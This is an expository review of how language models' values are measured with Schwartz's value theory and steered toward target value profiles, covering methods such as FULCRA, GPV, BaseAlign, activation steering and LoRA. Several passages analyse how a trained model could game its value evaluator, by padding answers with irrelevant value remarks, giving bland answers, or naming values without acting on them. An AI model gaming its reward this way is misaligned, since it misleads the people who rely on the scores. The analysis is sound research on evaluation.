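The way GPT-4 labelled the answers probably also accounts for some of the separation. An answer that helps someone commit a crime opposes social order almost by definition, so GPT-4 is likely to mark it as opposing security or conformity. The picture shows that the value labels preserve much of the difference between safe and unsafe answers, but it doesn't show that values cause the difference.

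The evaluator can also give an answer a low value score because it lacks an explanation. Yao and colleagues used it to compare models on more than 1,500 adversarial questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than Llama 2 on security, conformity and benevolence, mainly because they only refused, while Llama 2 also mentioned the dangers and suggested legal alternatives. Llama 2's answers are probably more useful, but a short refusal is not evidence of weaker safety values. In the preprint, which used 500 questions and a different evaluator, the two GPT models scored higher than Llama 2.

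Only one example, the workplace manipulation case, supports the claim that the value space covers risks missing from existing lists. Yao and colleagues mark the model's praise for weekend work as supporting achievement and opposing self-direction and security. To show that the ten values can reveal new problems, researchers could leave a category of risk out of the training data and check whether the evaluator still flags it. They would also need to count false alarms, since advice to follow a strict study plan might get nearly the same vector.

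### Separating reading from scoring

A small evaluator trained on limited examples may fail when an answer expresses a value in an unfamiliar way. A large model handles varied wording better, but its understanding of a value may differ from the intended definition. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) is designed to combine the strengths of both. A large model first summarises the answer as a general concept, such as "encourage human to succeed". A small model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, then decides whether the concept supports a value, in this case achievement. If the definition of a value changes, only the small model needs retraining.

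Yao, Yi and Xie compared more than 15 evaluators on over 13,000 labelled examples from three value systems and found that this combination offered the best balance. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for comparing the values of language models, adopted CLAVE for the same reasons.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) present Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV) in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. GPT-3.5 Turbo first turns a text into short statements that each reveal something the text's author cares about, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, judges whether a statement is relevant to a value. If it is, the score is the probability that the statement supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. GPV then averages the scores for each value.

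GPV leaves out irrelevant statements, whereas FULCRA counts them as 0. Suppose a model writes 100 answers. Two support tradition and the rest have nothing to do with it, while 60 support security and 40 oppose it. Averaging FULCRA's labels gives 0.02 for tradition and 0.20 for security. If each answer contributed one clear statement to GPV, security would still score about 0.20, but tradition would score close to 1 and rank above it. FULCRA's average depends on both how often a value comes up and how the model treats it. GPV's average depends only on the second, but it may be based on very little text.

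ValueLlama correctly classified whether a statement supports or opposes a value in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 87.5 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Always choosing "supports" would have been correct for 73 percent of the 200 test items, which came from psychological questionnaires. Questionnaire items are written to express a value clearly, which few chatbot answers are.

Ye and colleagues then applied GPV to 791 blogs. About 87 percent of individual scores had the same direction as the blogger's average for that value. This could mean that bloggers have stable values, or that most people's writing supports much the same values. A map of the scores only roughly resembled Schwartz's circle, with conservation far from the other three groups.

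The comparison with an older tool, which counts words associated with each value, was less encouraging. Correlations between the two tools' scores for the same higher-order group ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. With 791 blogs, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only the one for self-enhancement clearly did. Ye and colleagues interpret the small correlations as support for GPV because most had the expected sign. They also give examples of the older tool's errors, such as counting "friendly" when the blogger is describing a classmate. But agreement with a tool that makes such errors is weak evidence for GPV, and if the tool is accurate despite them, correlations this low count against GPV.

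They also applied GPV to 17 language models and used the results to predict the models' safety scores. Schwartz's values predicted the scores less well than VSM, a framework for comparing national cultures. With only 17 models, this comparison is tentative, but it suggests that Schwartz's values are less closely linked to safety than the FULCRA results imply.

### Rating and ranking

FULCRA's five prompts all went to GPT-4, so they could not show whether a different model would have given different labels. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models rate the same texts from −10 to +10, using 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. For 48 percent of the texts, at least one model gave a positive rating, meaning that the text supported the value, and another gave a negative rating, meaning that the text opposed it. Some of these conflicts may be between a +1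 and a −1, but the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 7.1 points.

The models agreed more when comparing how strongly two texts express a value than when scoring each text on its own. Kim and colleagues therefore had the models compare texts in pairs and looked for the scores that best fit the results. If θ(A) and θ(B) are the scores of two texts, the probability that a model ranks A higher is σ(θ(A) − θ(B)), the same formula that reward models use for preferences. To score a new answer, a model ranks it against texts that already have scores.

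| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with opposite signs from different models | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking is better on every measure, although the models still assign different signs to more than a quarter of the texts. Comparisons alone also don't determine the zero point, so it takes an extra assumption to tell whether the text ranked lowest on security opposes security or merely has little to do with it. Kim and colleagues also calculate the scores separately for each value, so +5 for security and +5 for power need not represent equally strong support. Such scores don't fit well in a value space, where a vector is supposed to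 show how strongly a model supports one value compared with another.

### Which values models mix up

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value, and asked which value each text expressed most clearly. Across 20 models, the first choice was right 68.3 percent of the time, and the right value was among the top three 89.2 percent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9 percent right on its first choice.

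About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, roughly twice the number expected if each model's errors were shuffled at random. Many of the confusions ran mostly in one direction. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5 percent of the universalism texts, so a demand for equal treatment can be misread as kindness, but they mistook benevolence for universalism in only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts. They also tended to mistake tradition for conformity and conformity for security, while they confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions.

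Averaging many answers can cancel out errors in opposite directions, but not errors that consistently go the same way. Together, the models' first choices overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The size of each error also varies by model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mistook universalism for benevolence in 80 percent of cases, so changing the judge could shift a value profile even if the answers stayed the same.

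The task was harder than FULCRA's in some ways. The models were given the names of the values without definitions, and had to choose one value even when a text expressed two. Two human annotators also found the task difficult, and chose the same value for only 62.4 percent of the texts.

But the texts were unusually clear, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those for which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini had independently chosen the same value. The two models agreed on only about a third of the 43,165 texts they both labelled, partly because GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that a text expressed no value. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary text.

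### When does a text express a value at all?

A judge has to decide whether a value is present before it can decide between neighbouring values. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested how well models do this on 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which human annotators had labelled with the 19 values of the refined theory. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases that it finds. F1 avoids the problem with FULCRA's accuracy figures, because a model that never detects tradition scores 0 for tradition, however rare tradition is.

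The best system reached an average F1 of 0.332 across the 19 values. Deciding whether a sentence expressed any value was much easier, with an F1 of about 0.73. General-purpose language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse than a group of small models trained for the task. Single sentences are harder to judge than whole answers, and 19 values are harder to separate than ten, so FULCRA's evaluator might well do better. Still, 0.332 is far below 87 percent, though part of the difference comes from the choice of measure.

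Yeste and Rosso got much of their improvement by changing a threshold. Classifiers usually report a value when its probability is above 0.5, and rare values seldom get that high. Choosing a better threshold raised the average F1 of a standard model from 0.282 to 0.315, without changing what the model had learned.

Large models also seem to have different thresholds for marking a value as present. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), Wu and Piper collected morals that people and language models had written for the same stories, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which of Schwartz's values each moral expressed. GPT-4o marked no value in 35.9 percent of the human morals, while Gemini marked none in 4.8 percent. The two models still agreed on 85.3 percent of individual labels. Each moral has ten labels, so the models can agree on nine of them and still disagree about whether the moral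 expresses any value.

Both judges found values more often in morals written by models than in those written by people. GPT-4o found no values in only 2.6 percent of the models' morals, and Gemini found none in 0.1 percent. Models may state values more openly than people do, or the judges may recognise values more easily in the kind of prose that models write. Wu and Piper had no human labels for comparison, and they warn against treating the judges' labels as ground truth.

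The two judges largely agreed on which values were most common, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The order of a model's values may therefore be easier to measure than their exact levels, but the distance to a target vector depends on those levels.

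## How is a model trained toward a target vector?

BaseAlign trains a language model by rewarding answers whose value vectors lie close to a target vector. Yao and colleagues outlined the idea in their 2023 preprint without testing it, then used it in the 2024 version to train a small model toward a safety target and toward the average survey answers of three countries. Human graders and an outside reward model rated the safety-trained model less harmful than one trained on preferences. The evidence for the national targets is weaker because it comes only from the value evaluator that also supplied the reward.

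### The reward

Preference training relies on a reward model that has learned which answers people prefer. BaseAlign replaces it with the value evaluator and a distance. For a prompt p and an answer r, the reward is

R(p, r) = −dist(v, t)

where v is the evaluator's vector for the answer and t is the target vector. The reward is 0 when the two vectors match and becomes more negative as they move apart.

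At each training step, the language model writes an answer to a prompt. The evaluator scores the answer on each value, and these scores form the vector v. PPO then adjusts the language model to make answers with v closer to t more likely. A standard penalty for drifting from the original model makes it harder to earn reward with strange text.

Engineers can change the goal by changing only the ten numbers in t. The evaluator stays the same, whereas a preference-based reward model would need new comparisons from people with different priorities. But the language model still needs retraining for every target. Yao and colleagues' retraining took five passes through the prompts, each about 12 hours on one A100 processor. That is feasible for a country but a lot for one person, and Yao and colleagues also propose targets based on individual users' questionnaires.

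### Scoring two answers

The safety target assigns 1 to achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and 0 to the other five values. Yao and colleagues included the last four because they separated safe answers from unsafe ones in FULCRA, and added achievement to represent basic capability. The table applies this target to the two answers about the price of a hitman. Answer A warns the user and offers help, and answer B lists prices.

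| | Achievement | Security | Conformity | Benevolence | Universalism | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yao and colleagues say they used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. Answer A differs from the target on two values and answer B on four, so their rewards are −2 and −4. Adding up the absolute differences gives −2 and −6, because an answer that opposes security is 2 away from a target of 1. Answer A gets the higher reward either way, but the second measure penalises opposing a value twice as much as ignoring it. That seems sensible, because Hamming distance gives a price list for murder the same penalty on security as an answer that merely leaves safety out.

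Answer A loses a point on achievement because it does not do what the user asked. It still wins because the target contains four values linked to safety and only one linked to helpfulness. This ratio depends on how Schwartz divided his circle of values, which he called arbitrary, and not on a decision that safety should count four times as much. If the axes were his four higher-order groups, the safety values would fall into two groups and the ratio would be two to one.

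### The safety experiment

Yao and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model from Stanford. They trained it on 15,328 adversarial prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and compared BaseAlign with two versions of ordinary preference training. The first version used a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons between the same answers that were used to train the value evaluator. The second used five times as many comparisons. All three methods used the same PPO settings and the same type of model to supply the reward.

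The tests covered 1,523 prompts for harmlessness and 1,177 for helpfulness. An open reward model not used in training scored the answers. GPT-4 also compared answers to 300 prompts, and human annotators compared answers to 100.

BaseAlign produced less harmful answers than preference training with the same data, and lost less helpfulness. It did about as well as preference training with five times the data. Alpaca had given the insurance scammer ideas, but after training it refused and warned him that scams are illegal and dangerous. When a user asked which poison would get rid of a cat, the original model recommended a rodenticide, while the trained one suggested trapping the cat and releasing it elsewhere.

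The human graders and the open reward model provide the best evidence that BaseAlign did more than raise its own evaluator's scores. GPT-4 is less independent because it produced most of the labels used to train that evaluator. The graders' instructions listed 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech, theft and privacy violations, so the experiment supports BaseAlign as a way to meet the older goal of avoiding listed risks. It did not test whether basic values protect against risks missing from such lists.

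The comparison with preference training is not entirely fair, because the preference-based reward models learned only about harmlessness, while BaseAlign's target included achievement, which rewards completing the user's task. That difference alone could explain why BaseAlign lost less helpfulness. A better baseline would also have rewarded helpfulness.

Yao and colleagues also say that BaseAlign needs less data. It needs fewer answers, but each answer has more labels. Two answers give the evaluator 20 value labels but give a preference-based reward model only one comparison, so even with five times the data, the preference-based model had fewer labels to learn from. Value labels are also slower to produce.

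### A second group's results

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University later ran BaseAlign with a different evaluator, GPV, which scores statements extracted from a text. On a reward model where higher scores are better, their version scored −1.40 for harmlessness and 2.13 for helpfulness, compared with −1.52 and 2.15 for the original BaseAlign.

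These results are close. Under the usual formula for reward models, a difference of 0.12 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 53 percent of the time. BaseAlign therefore seems to work with another evaluator and when other researchers use it. But Ye and colleagues did not include a model trained on preferences, so their results don't confirm that BaseAlign is better than preference training.

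They also derived a target from data instead of choosing one. Using about 16,000 human preferences, they looked for the vector that was closest to the preferred answers and furthest from the rejected ones:

t* = argminₜ Σ (|t − v(preferred)| − |t − v(rejected)|)

Ye and colleagues write that the result closely matches the original safety target. Both have 1 for security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, but the result has 0 for achievement and 1 for hedonism, where the original has 1 and 0.

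The target of 1 for hedonism may not reflect a strong preference. If every preferred answer scores just 0.01 higher on hedonism than the rejected one, the sum is lowest at the top of the scale, so the method sets the target there. A target found this way can show which direction people prefer without showing how strongly.

### From survey answers to a national target

For their national targets, Yao and colleagues used 37,611 questionnaires from 22 countries in the European Social Survey. They converted the answers, which run from 1 to 6, to a scale from −1 to +1 and averaged them by country. If s is the original score, the rescaled score is

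x = (s − 3.5) / 2.5

An average of 5.13 for benevolence, for example, becomes 0.65. The three national targets are:

| Value | United Kingdom | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Achievement | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.13 |
| Power | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| Security | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
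| Conformity | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Universalism | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Yao and colleagues trained a model toward each country's target and toward two simpler targets that focused on security and benevolence. The distance between the model's values and the target fell in every case.

| Target | Distance before training | Distance after BaseAlign |
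|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.001 | 0.512 |
| Benevolence | 0.832 | 0.794 |
| United Kingdom | 3.298 | 2.243 |
| France | 3.384 | 2.519 |
| Netherlands | 3.169 | 2.408 |

The distance to security almost halved, while the distance to benevolence fell by less than 5 percent. The evaluator is also least accurate on benevolence, which may have made the reward harder to learn from.

The distances to the three countries fell by between 24 and 32 percent. However, the countries are much closer to one another than the trained models are to any of them. Measured by summed differences, the UK target is 0.93 from both the French and Dutch targets, which are 1.24 apart. The model trained toward the UK was still 2.24 from its target. Much of the improvement could therefore come from what the three countries share, such as high scores for benevolence and universalism. Yao and colleagues report only each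 model's distance to its own target, so it is unclear whether the UK model ended up closest to the UK.

The trained models show one sign of having picked up national differences. The Dutch target puts self-direction above security, while the French target puts security slightly higher. The models kept these orders, and security rose much less in the Dutch version than in the French one. The larger Dutch gap is reasonable evidence of a difference, but the French gap is only 0.03, so another training run could easily reverse it.

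### Which distance did they use?

Hamming distance cannot have produced the national results. It counts the entries that differ between two vectors, and no entry in the UK target is exactly −1, 0 or +1. (Achievement is 0.0029 before rounding.) Any answer labelled with those whole numbers would therefore differ from the target on all ten values. Every answer would get a reward of −10, and the model would learn nothing about which answers were better.

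Rounding the targets to whole numbers would not solve this. The UK and French targets would both become 1 for benevolence and universalism and 0 for everything else, so Alpaca would be equally far from both. But Yao and colleagues report distances of 3.298 for one country and 3.384 for the other.

They most likely added up absolute differences, as Ye and colleagues did in their version. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which compares the values models state with the actions they choose, also uses this distance, because counting matches doesn't measure how large a mismatch is.

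Summing differences causes another problem when each answer gets its own reward. Suppose the target for self-direction is 0.48 and each answer is labeled 0 or +1. A model that supports self-direction in 48 percent of its answers would match the target on average, but its average distance per answer would be 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.50. A model that never supports self-direction would have a distance of 0.48, so it would get slightly more reward.

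With whole-number labels, the ideal answer has the label nearest the target for each value. The UK and France would therefore have the same ideal answer, one that supports benevolence and universalism and is unrelated to the other eight values. The Dutch ideal answer would also support self-direction, because the Dutch target for that value is just above 0.5.

The evaluator returns fractions (the cat answer scored 0.21 on security), so a model can get closer to 0.48 by writing text that receives a middling score. But a middling score may mean that the evaluator is unsure, not that the answer moderately supports the value. A reward based on the average of many answers would fit a national profile better, because some answers could support a value strongly while others ignored it.

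The final UK distance is 2.243, but no vector of whole-number labels (−1, 0 or +1) is closer than 2.56 to the UK target when all ten values count. Yao and colleagues must have used fractional scores, averaged the answers before measuring the distance, or left some values out.

### What does zero mean?

A 0 in an answer's vector means the answer has no clear connection with a value. In a national target, 0 corresponds to 3.5, the midpoint of the survey scale, which falls between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me". Four of the six options express some similarity, so a person at the midpoint identifies with the value to some extent.

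Training toward a negative score can reverse the meaning of what people said. The UK score of −0.24 for power corresponds to an original score of about 2.9, close to "a little like me". Training toward −0.24 rewards answers that mildly oppose power, although the average respondent expressed mild similarity to someone who values it.

Yao and colleagues do not mention centring each person's answers, as Schwartz recommends. The average of the UK target is about 0.26. Subtracting it would make stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity negative, because they rank below average in the UK. Without centring, training toward the target encourages support for values that British respondents treated as low priorities. The conversion also preserves differences between countries in how readily people agree with survey items.

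Scoring answers on the survey's own scale removes part of the mismatch. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a model rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer reflects a value, and compares the ratings with a user's profile. But an answer unrelated to a value then gets a low rating, as does one that rejects the value, so the problem now occurs at the bottom of the scale instead of the middle.

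### Pulling every answer toward the whole profile

BaseAlign compares each answer with all ten target values, even when most are irrelevant to the question, whereas a person who values security does not bring it up in every conversation.

Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. Clear instructions might support achievement and nothing else, so they would get a reward of −4 under the safety target. The model could get a higher reward by adding a warning about security, a reminder to follow the rules, a kind remark and a comment about equal access to the internet. These additions would bring the answer closer to the target without improving the instructions.

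The trained model's reply to the insurance scammer scored almost 1 on security, conformity and benevolence, and about −0.01 on universalism. Its summed distance from the target on those four values was 1.02, nearly all of it from universalism. It is hard to see why a good refusal should also express concern for all people and for nature.

The zeros in the target also affect a response's score. If a user asks how to track his daughter's phone, the model might suggest that he discuss it with her and respect her decision. That advice supports self-direction, for which the safety target is 0, so the response could lose a point.

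The code that Yao and colleagues used seems to have reduced this problem. Ye and colleagues report that the code left out any value on which the answer scored between −0.3 and 0.3. With this rule, the two hitman answers get 0 and −2 by counting mismatches, or 0 and −4 by summing differences. The router instructions get 0, so extra remarks would not raise their score.

But under this rule, an answer that expresses no values also gets 0, the best possible reward, because there is nothing left to compare. A model could learn to avoid opposing the target by giving bland answers instead of supporting it. Ye and colleagues removed the rule and got better results, although they don't report how much of the improvement came from this change alone. Later methods try to select the values relevant to a question before comparing anything.

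### Targets that combine conflicting values

The safety target sets achievement, benevolence and universalism all to 1. Few people would have this profile, because achievement lies opposite the other two on Schwartz's circle.

A target that sets both achievement and benevolence to 1 isn't necessarily a bad one for a model, since an answer that helps a nurse prepare for an exam can support both. But when a question forces a choice between them, the target provides no rule for deciding which should take priority. Yao and colleagues had criticised the helpful, honest and harmless principle for much the same reason, yet their safety target doesn't use the unequal numbers that the value space allows.

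Such a target may also be harder to reach if models contain similar oppositions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the arrangement of directions associated with values inside several models with Schwartz's circle. For the four higher-order groups, the fit was about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, which was better than for random directions. The fit was lower for the ten separate values. This gives some reason to expect that training on one value could work against another, but the positions of these directions do not show what happens during training.

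### Is this different from training on several rewards?

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then maximise a weighted sum of the two. A higher score is always better, and the weights determine how much helpfulness to give up for more safety. BaseAlign also combines several scores, but it minimises their distance from a target, which can penalise too much of a value as well as too little. If the target for hedonism is 0.3, an answer that scores 0.9 does worse than one that scores 0.4. When the target is 1, the maximum score, a higher score is again always better. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the safety target rewards five value scores, equally weighted, and penalises any support for or opposition to the other five. Apart from that penalty, it is an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. National targets differ more from a weighted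 sum because most of their entries are well inside the scale, but they also have the weakest evidence.

### Measuring success with the reward

The evaluator that supplied the reward also measured the distances to the national targets. If it tends to wrongly score polite wording as benevolence, training would make the model more polite and raise its benevolence score. The measured distance would then fall, even though the model's advice might be no kinder than before.

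Models could also learn to name the right values without acting on them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tries to prevent this by instructing the judge to ignore words such as "benevolence" and "security" and rate only what the text recommends and the reasons it gives. The BaseAlign evaluator had no such rule, though it may have learned something similar from its training labels.

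For the safety target, Yao and colleagues had other judges to check the evaluator against. They could have checked it for the national targets by asking people from each country to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A second evaluator trained on different labels would have been a cheaper test.

Every result also comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed. PPO can give different results when the seed changes, and Yao and colleagues describe this kind of training as complex and unstable. Large effects, such as the fall in distance to the security target, would probably appear again in another run, but the change from 0.832 to 0.794 for benevolence might not.

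Yao and colleagues also note that they tried only Schwartz's theory, and they suggest comparing it with others, such as theories of morality. They would like to replace PPO with simpler methods such as DPO. They also say FULCRA covers too few situations and cultures, and they plan to recruit annotators from more countries. Ye and colleagues add that BaseAlign assumes a single, consistent target. A national average fits that assumption only by treating a country as one person, even if half its people put security first and half put it last.

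## How do newer methods steer a model's values?

BaseAlign needs new training for every target. Newer methods put the relevant part of a value profile in the prompt, change the model's internal activations while it writes, or attach small trained parts that engineers can swap. According to automatic judges, all three make answers fit a profile better, and prompting achieves much of this with very little extra computation. None has yet been shown to bring a model to a chosen point in the value space.

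Kang, Park and colleagues introduced an earlier method, value injection, in *From Values to Opinions* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on writing arguments and answering questions so that its output leaned toward a chosen set of value scores. Kim and colleagues credit the method with better predictions of people's opinions and behaviour, but each new set of scores required more training.

### Prompts, activations and adapters

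The simplest method is prompting. The developer describes the values in instructions placed before the user's question, so prompting also works on models whose weights are secret.

Activation steering works inside the model. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. To find a direction for a value, researchers run the model on pairs of answers, only one of which strongly expresses the value, and look for the main way in which the activations differ. They then add that direction while the model writes. For two values, the change at a layer is

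h ← h + α(v₁ + v₂)

where h is the layer's activations, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and α is the strength.

Adding the directions for two values works best when they don't interfere. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, each value gets 1 + c times the push it would get alone, so a cosine of −0.4 reduces the push to 0.6 times its original size. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found that value directions inside several models are arranged roughly as in Schwartz's circle, so directions for conflicting values may partly cancel.

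Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the model, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. With one adapter for each value, engineers can combine the adapters a user needs without training a model for that user.

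### Choosing two values for each question

Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh of the University of Michigan compare all three routes in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. Their profiles come from a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the US who completed the 57-item PVQ. They chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible, with each of the 19 values ranking highest in eight of them. This selection covers the value space well but overrepresents rare profiles, so the average result does not describe the average American.

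Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model rate each value's relevance to the question as 1 if central, 0.5 if partly relevant, and 0 if irrelevant. They multiply this rating by the user's centred score for the value and steer toward the two values with the highest products. If no value is relevant, they leave the answer unsteered. BaseAlign, by contrast, compares every answer with the whole profile.

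Marta, the invented respondent whose top value was benevolence, asks whether to accept a better job in another city even though her father depends on her help. For brevity, this example uses ten values instead of 19.

| Value | Marta's centred score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Security | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Achievement | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
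| Stimulation | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Power | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other four values | Various | 0 | 0.0 |

The targets are benevolence and self-direction. Security matters to Marta as much as self-direction does, but it is less relevant here. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as low priorities, in this case power and stimulation.

The rule works less well when a question involves only values that the user ranks below average. If Marta's question involved only power and stimulation, both products would be negative. Taken literally, the rule would then rank values unrelated to her question above these two, because the unrelated values' products are 0.

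The limit of two values is practical. Steering with more directions weakened the effect of each and made the text less coherent.

### The test questions

GPT models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values from different higher-order groups conflict. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but also delivers medicine to older neighbours who rely on this help, and has a sister with newborn twins. Most scenarios supplied the contrasting answers for activation steering and LoRA, about 137 pairs per value. Another 132 helped set the steering strength, and 132 formed the final test. Answering the test scenarios for each of 152 profiles gave 20,064 answers for each kind of personalisation.

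The instructions required the model to recommend one side in two to four sentences. Ordinary chatbots often lay out both sides, so the test probably makes differences in values easier to see.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also checked 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Only 92 were requests for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values, which is a quarter of the advice requests but about 0.2 percent of all the messages. They did not count conflicts in other kinds of requests or those that emerge later in a conversation.

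### How well did each route work?

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer reflected each value. The main measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities among the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the proportions of the ratings and priorities, and a lower value means a closer match. GPT-4o scored how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, from 1 to 5.

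| Condition on Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
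| LoRA | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| LoRA and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Telling the model a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity made almost no difference. Giving it only the values relevant to the question worked better than giving it the user's whole value profile, but most of that advantage seems to come from including the relevant values that the user considers low priorities. In a smaller run, removing these from the prompt lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as with the full profile. The full profile also listed low priorities, but it did not single out the relevant ones.

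LoRA with a prompt gave the best fit but lowered logical quality by about 0.6 points. Activation steering was worse than prompting on all three measures when each was used alone. Adding activation steering to the prompt improved the fit, but LoRA with the prompt was still better on every measure.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, with less tuning of the activation steering. The selected-value prompt alone reached a correlation of 0.541. Adding activation steering raised it only to 0.543, while logical quality fell from 3.49 to 2.74, below the rubric's "adequate" score of 3. LoRA with the prompt reached 0.593, but LoRA alone reached only 0.249. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they tested only prompts, the selected-value prompt reached 0.354 and the full-profile prompt 0.214. Selecting values therefore worked better than using the full profile on all three models,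 but adding activation steering to the prompt clearly helped on only one.

### What did human readers notice?

In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected values averaged 4.62 in answers personalised by prompt and 4.44 in ordinary answers, while ratings of other values hardly changed. The difference was small even though prompting had nearly tripled the rank correlation. A small shift can reorder values that start close together, but many users might not notice it.

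Human ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4o-mini's ratings (0.48). The human ratings did not cover LoRA or activation steering, so the only evidence that these methods express the right values comes from GPT-4o-mini. GPT models also wrote the scenarios and training answers, so these and the ratings may reflect the same view of what each value looks like.

Another 52 people rated the answers' logical quality, with averages of 4.10 for ordinary answers, 4.04 for prompted answers, and 3.88 for answers from LoRA with a prompt. GPT-4o's ratings fell much more across the same three conditions, from 3.97 to 3.41. The human averages are reassuring, but raters of the same answer agreed only slightly more often than chance.

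### Why were self-enhancement values harder?

The fit was generally worst for people who put self-enhancement first. With LoRA and a prompt, the correlation was 0.41 for people whose top value was dominance and 0.61 for those whose top value was protecting nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's ordinary training makes it cautious and considerate of others, so it has to change more to suit someone who wants power.

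The correlations before personalisation support this. They were −0.04 for the dominance group and 0.24 for the nature group. Personalisation raised them by 0.45 and 0.37 respectively, so the model moved further for people who valued dominance but still ended up less aligned with them. "Hard to steer" better describes the achievement group, which gained only 0.32.

Logical quality also fell further for values centred on the individual. When both selected values were of this kind, activation steering with a prompt scored 2.78. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o's scores were lower because of the values themselves, since even simple prompting scored 3.68 for these values and 3.86 for socially focused ones. That is plausible, but a model may also argue less well for values that its training discouraged. Human ratings broken down by value would help decide between these explanations.

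### Asking for a value at a given strength

The selection rule determines which values to express but not how strongly. VALUEFLOW, a system that Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also controls how strongly they are expressed. It covers Schwartz's values, moral foundations such as care and loyalty, duties such as gratitude and keeping promises, and human rights.

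Kim and colleagues first built an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. Seven language models voted on where each training text belonged in a theory's hierarchy, and people settled the unclear cases. Training then moved texts together if they shared a category and took the same side. For a text i and a matching text j, it reduces

−log(exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ))

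where s is a scaled similarity and the sum covers the other texts in the batch. The loss falls when the matching text is more similar to i than the others are. A second stage connected the four theories through 274 shared ideas, such as "helping others" and "restricting individual freedom".

The embedding reproduced the theories' hierarchies better than two alternatives, but its axes have no names, so a user could not choose a value to set. Kim and colleagues therefore returned to named values for steering and scoring. Their prompts ask a model to answer as someone who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). They tested ten models on 500 questions with 32 values and scored the answers with their ranking method.

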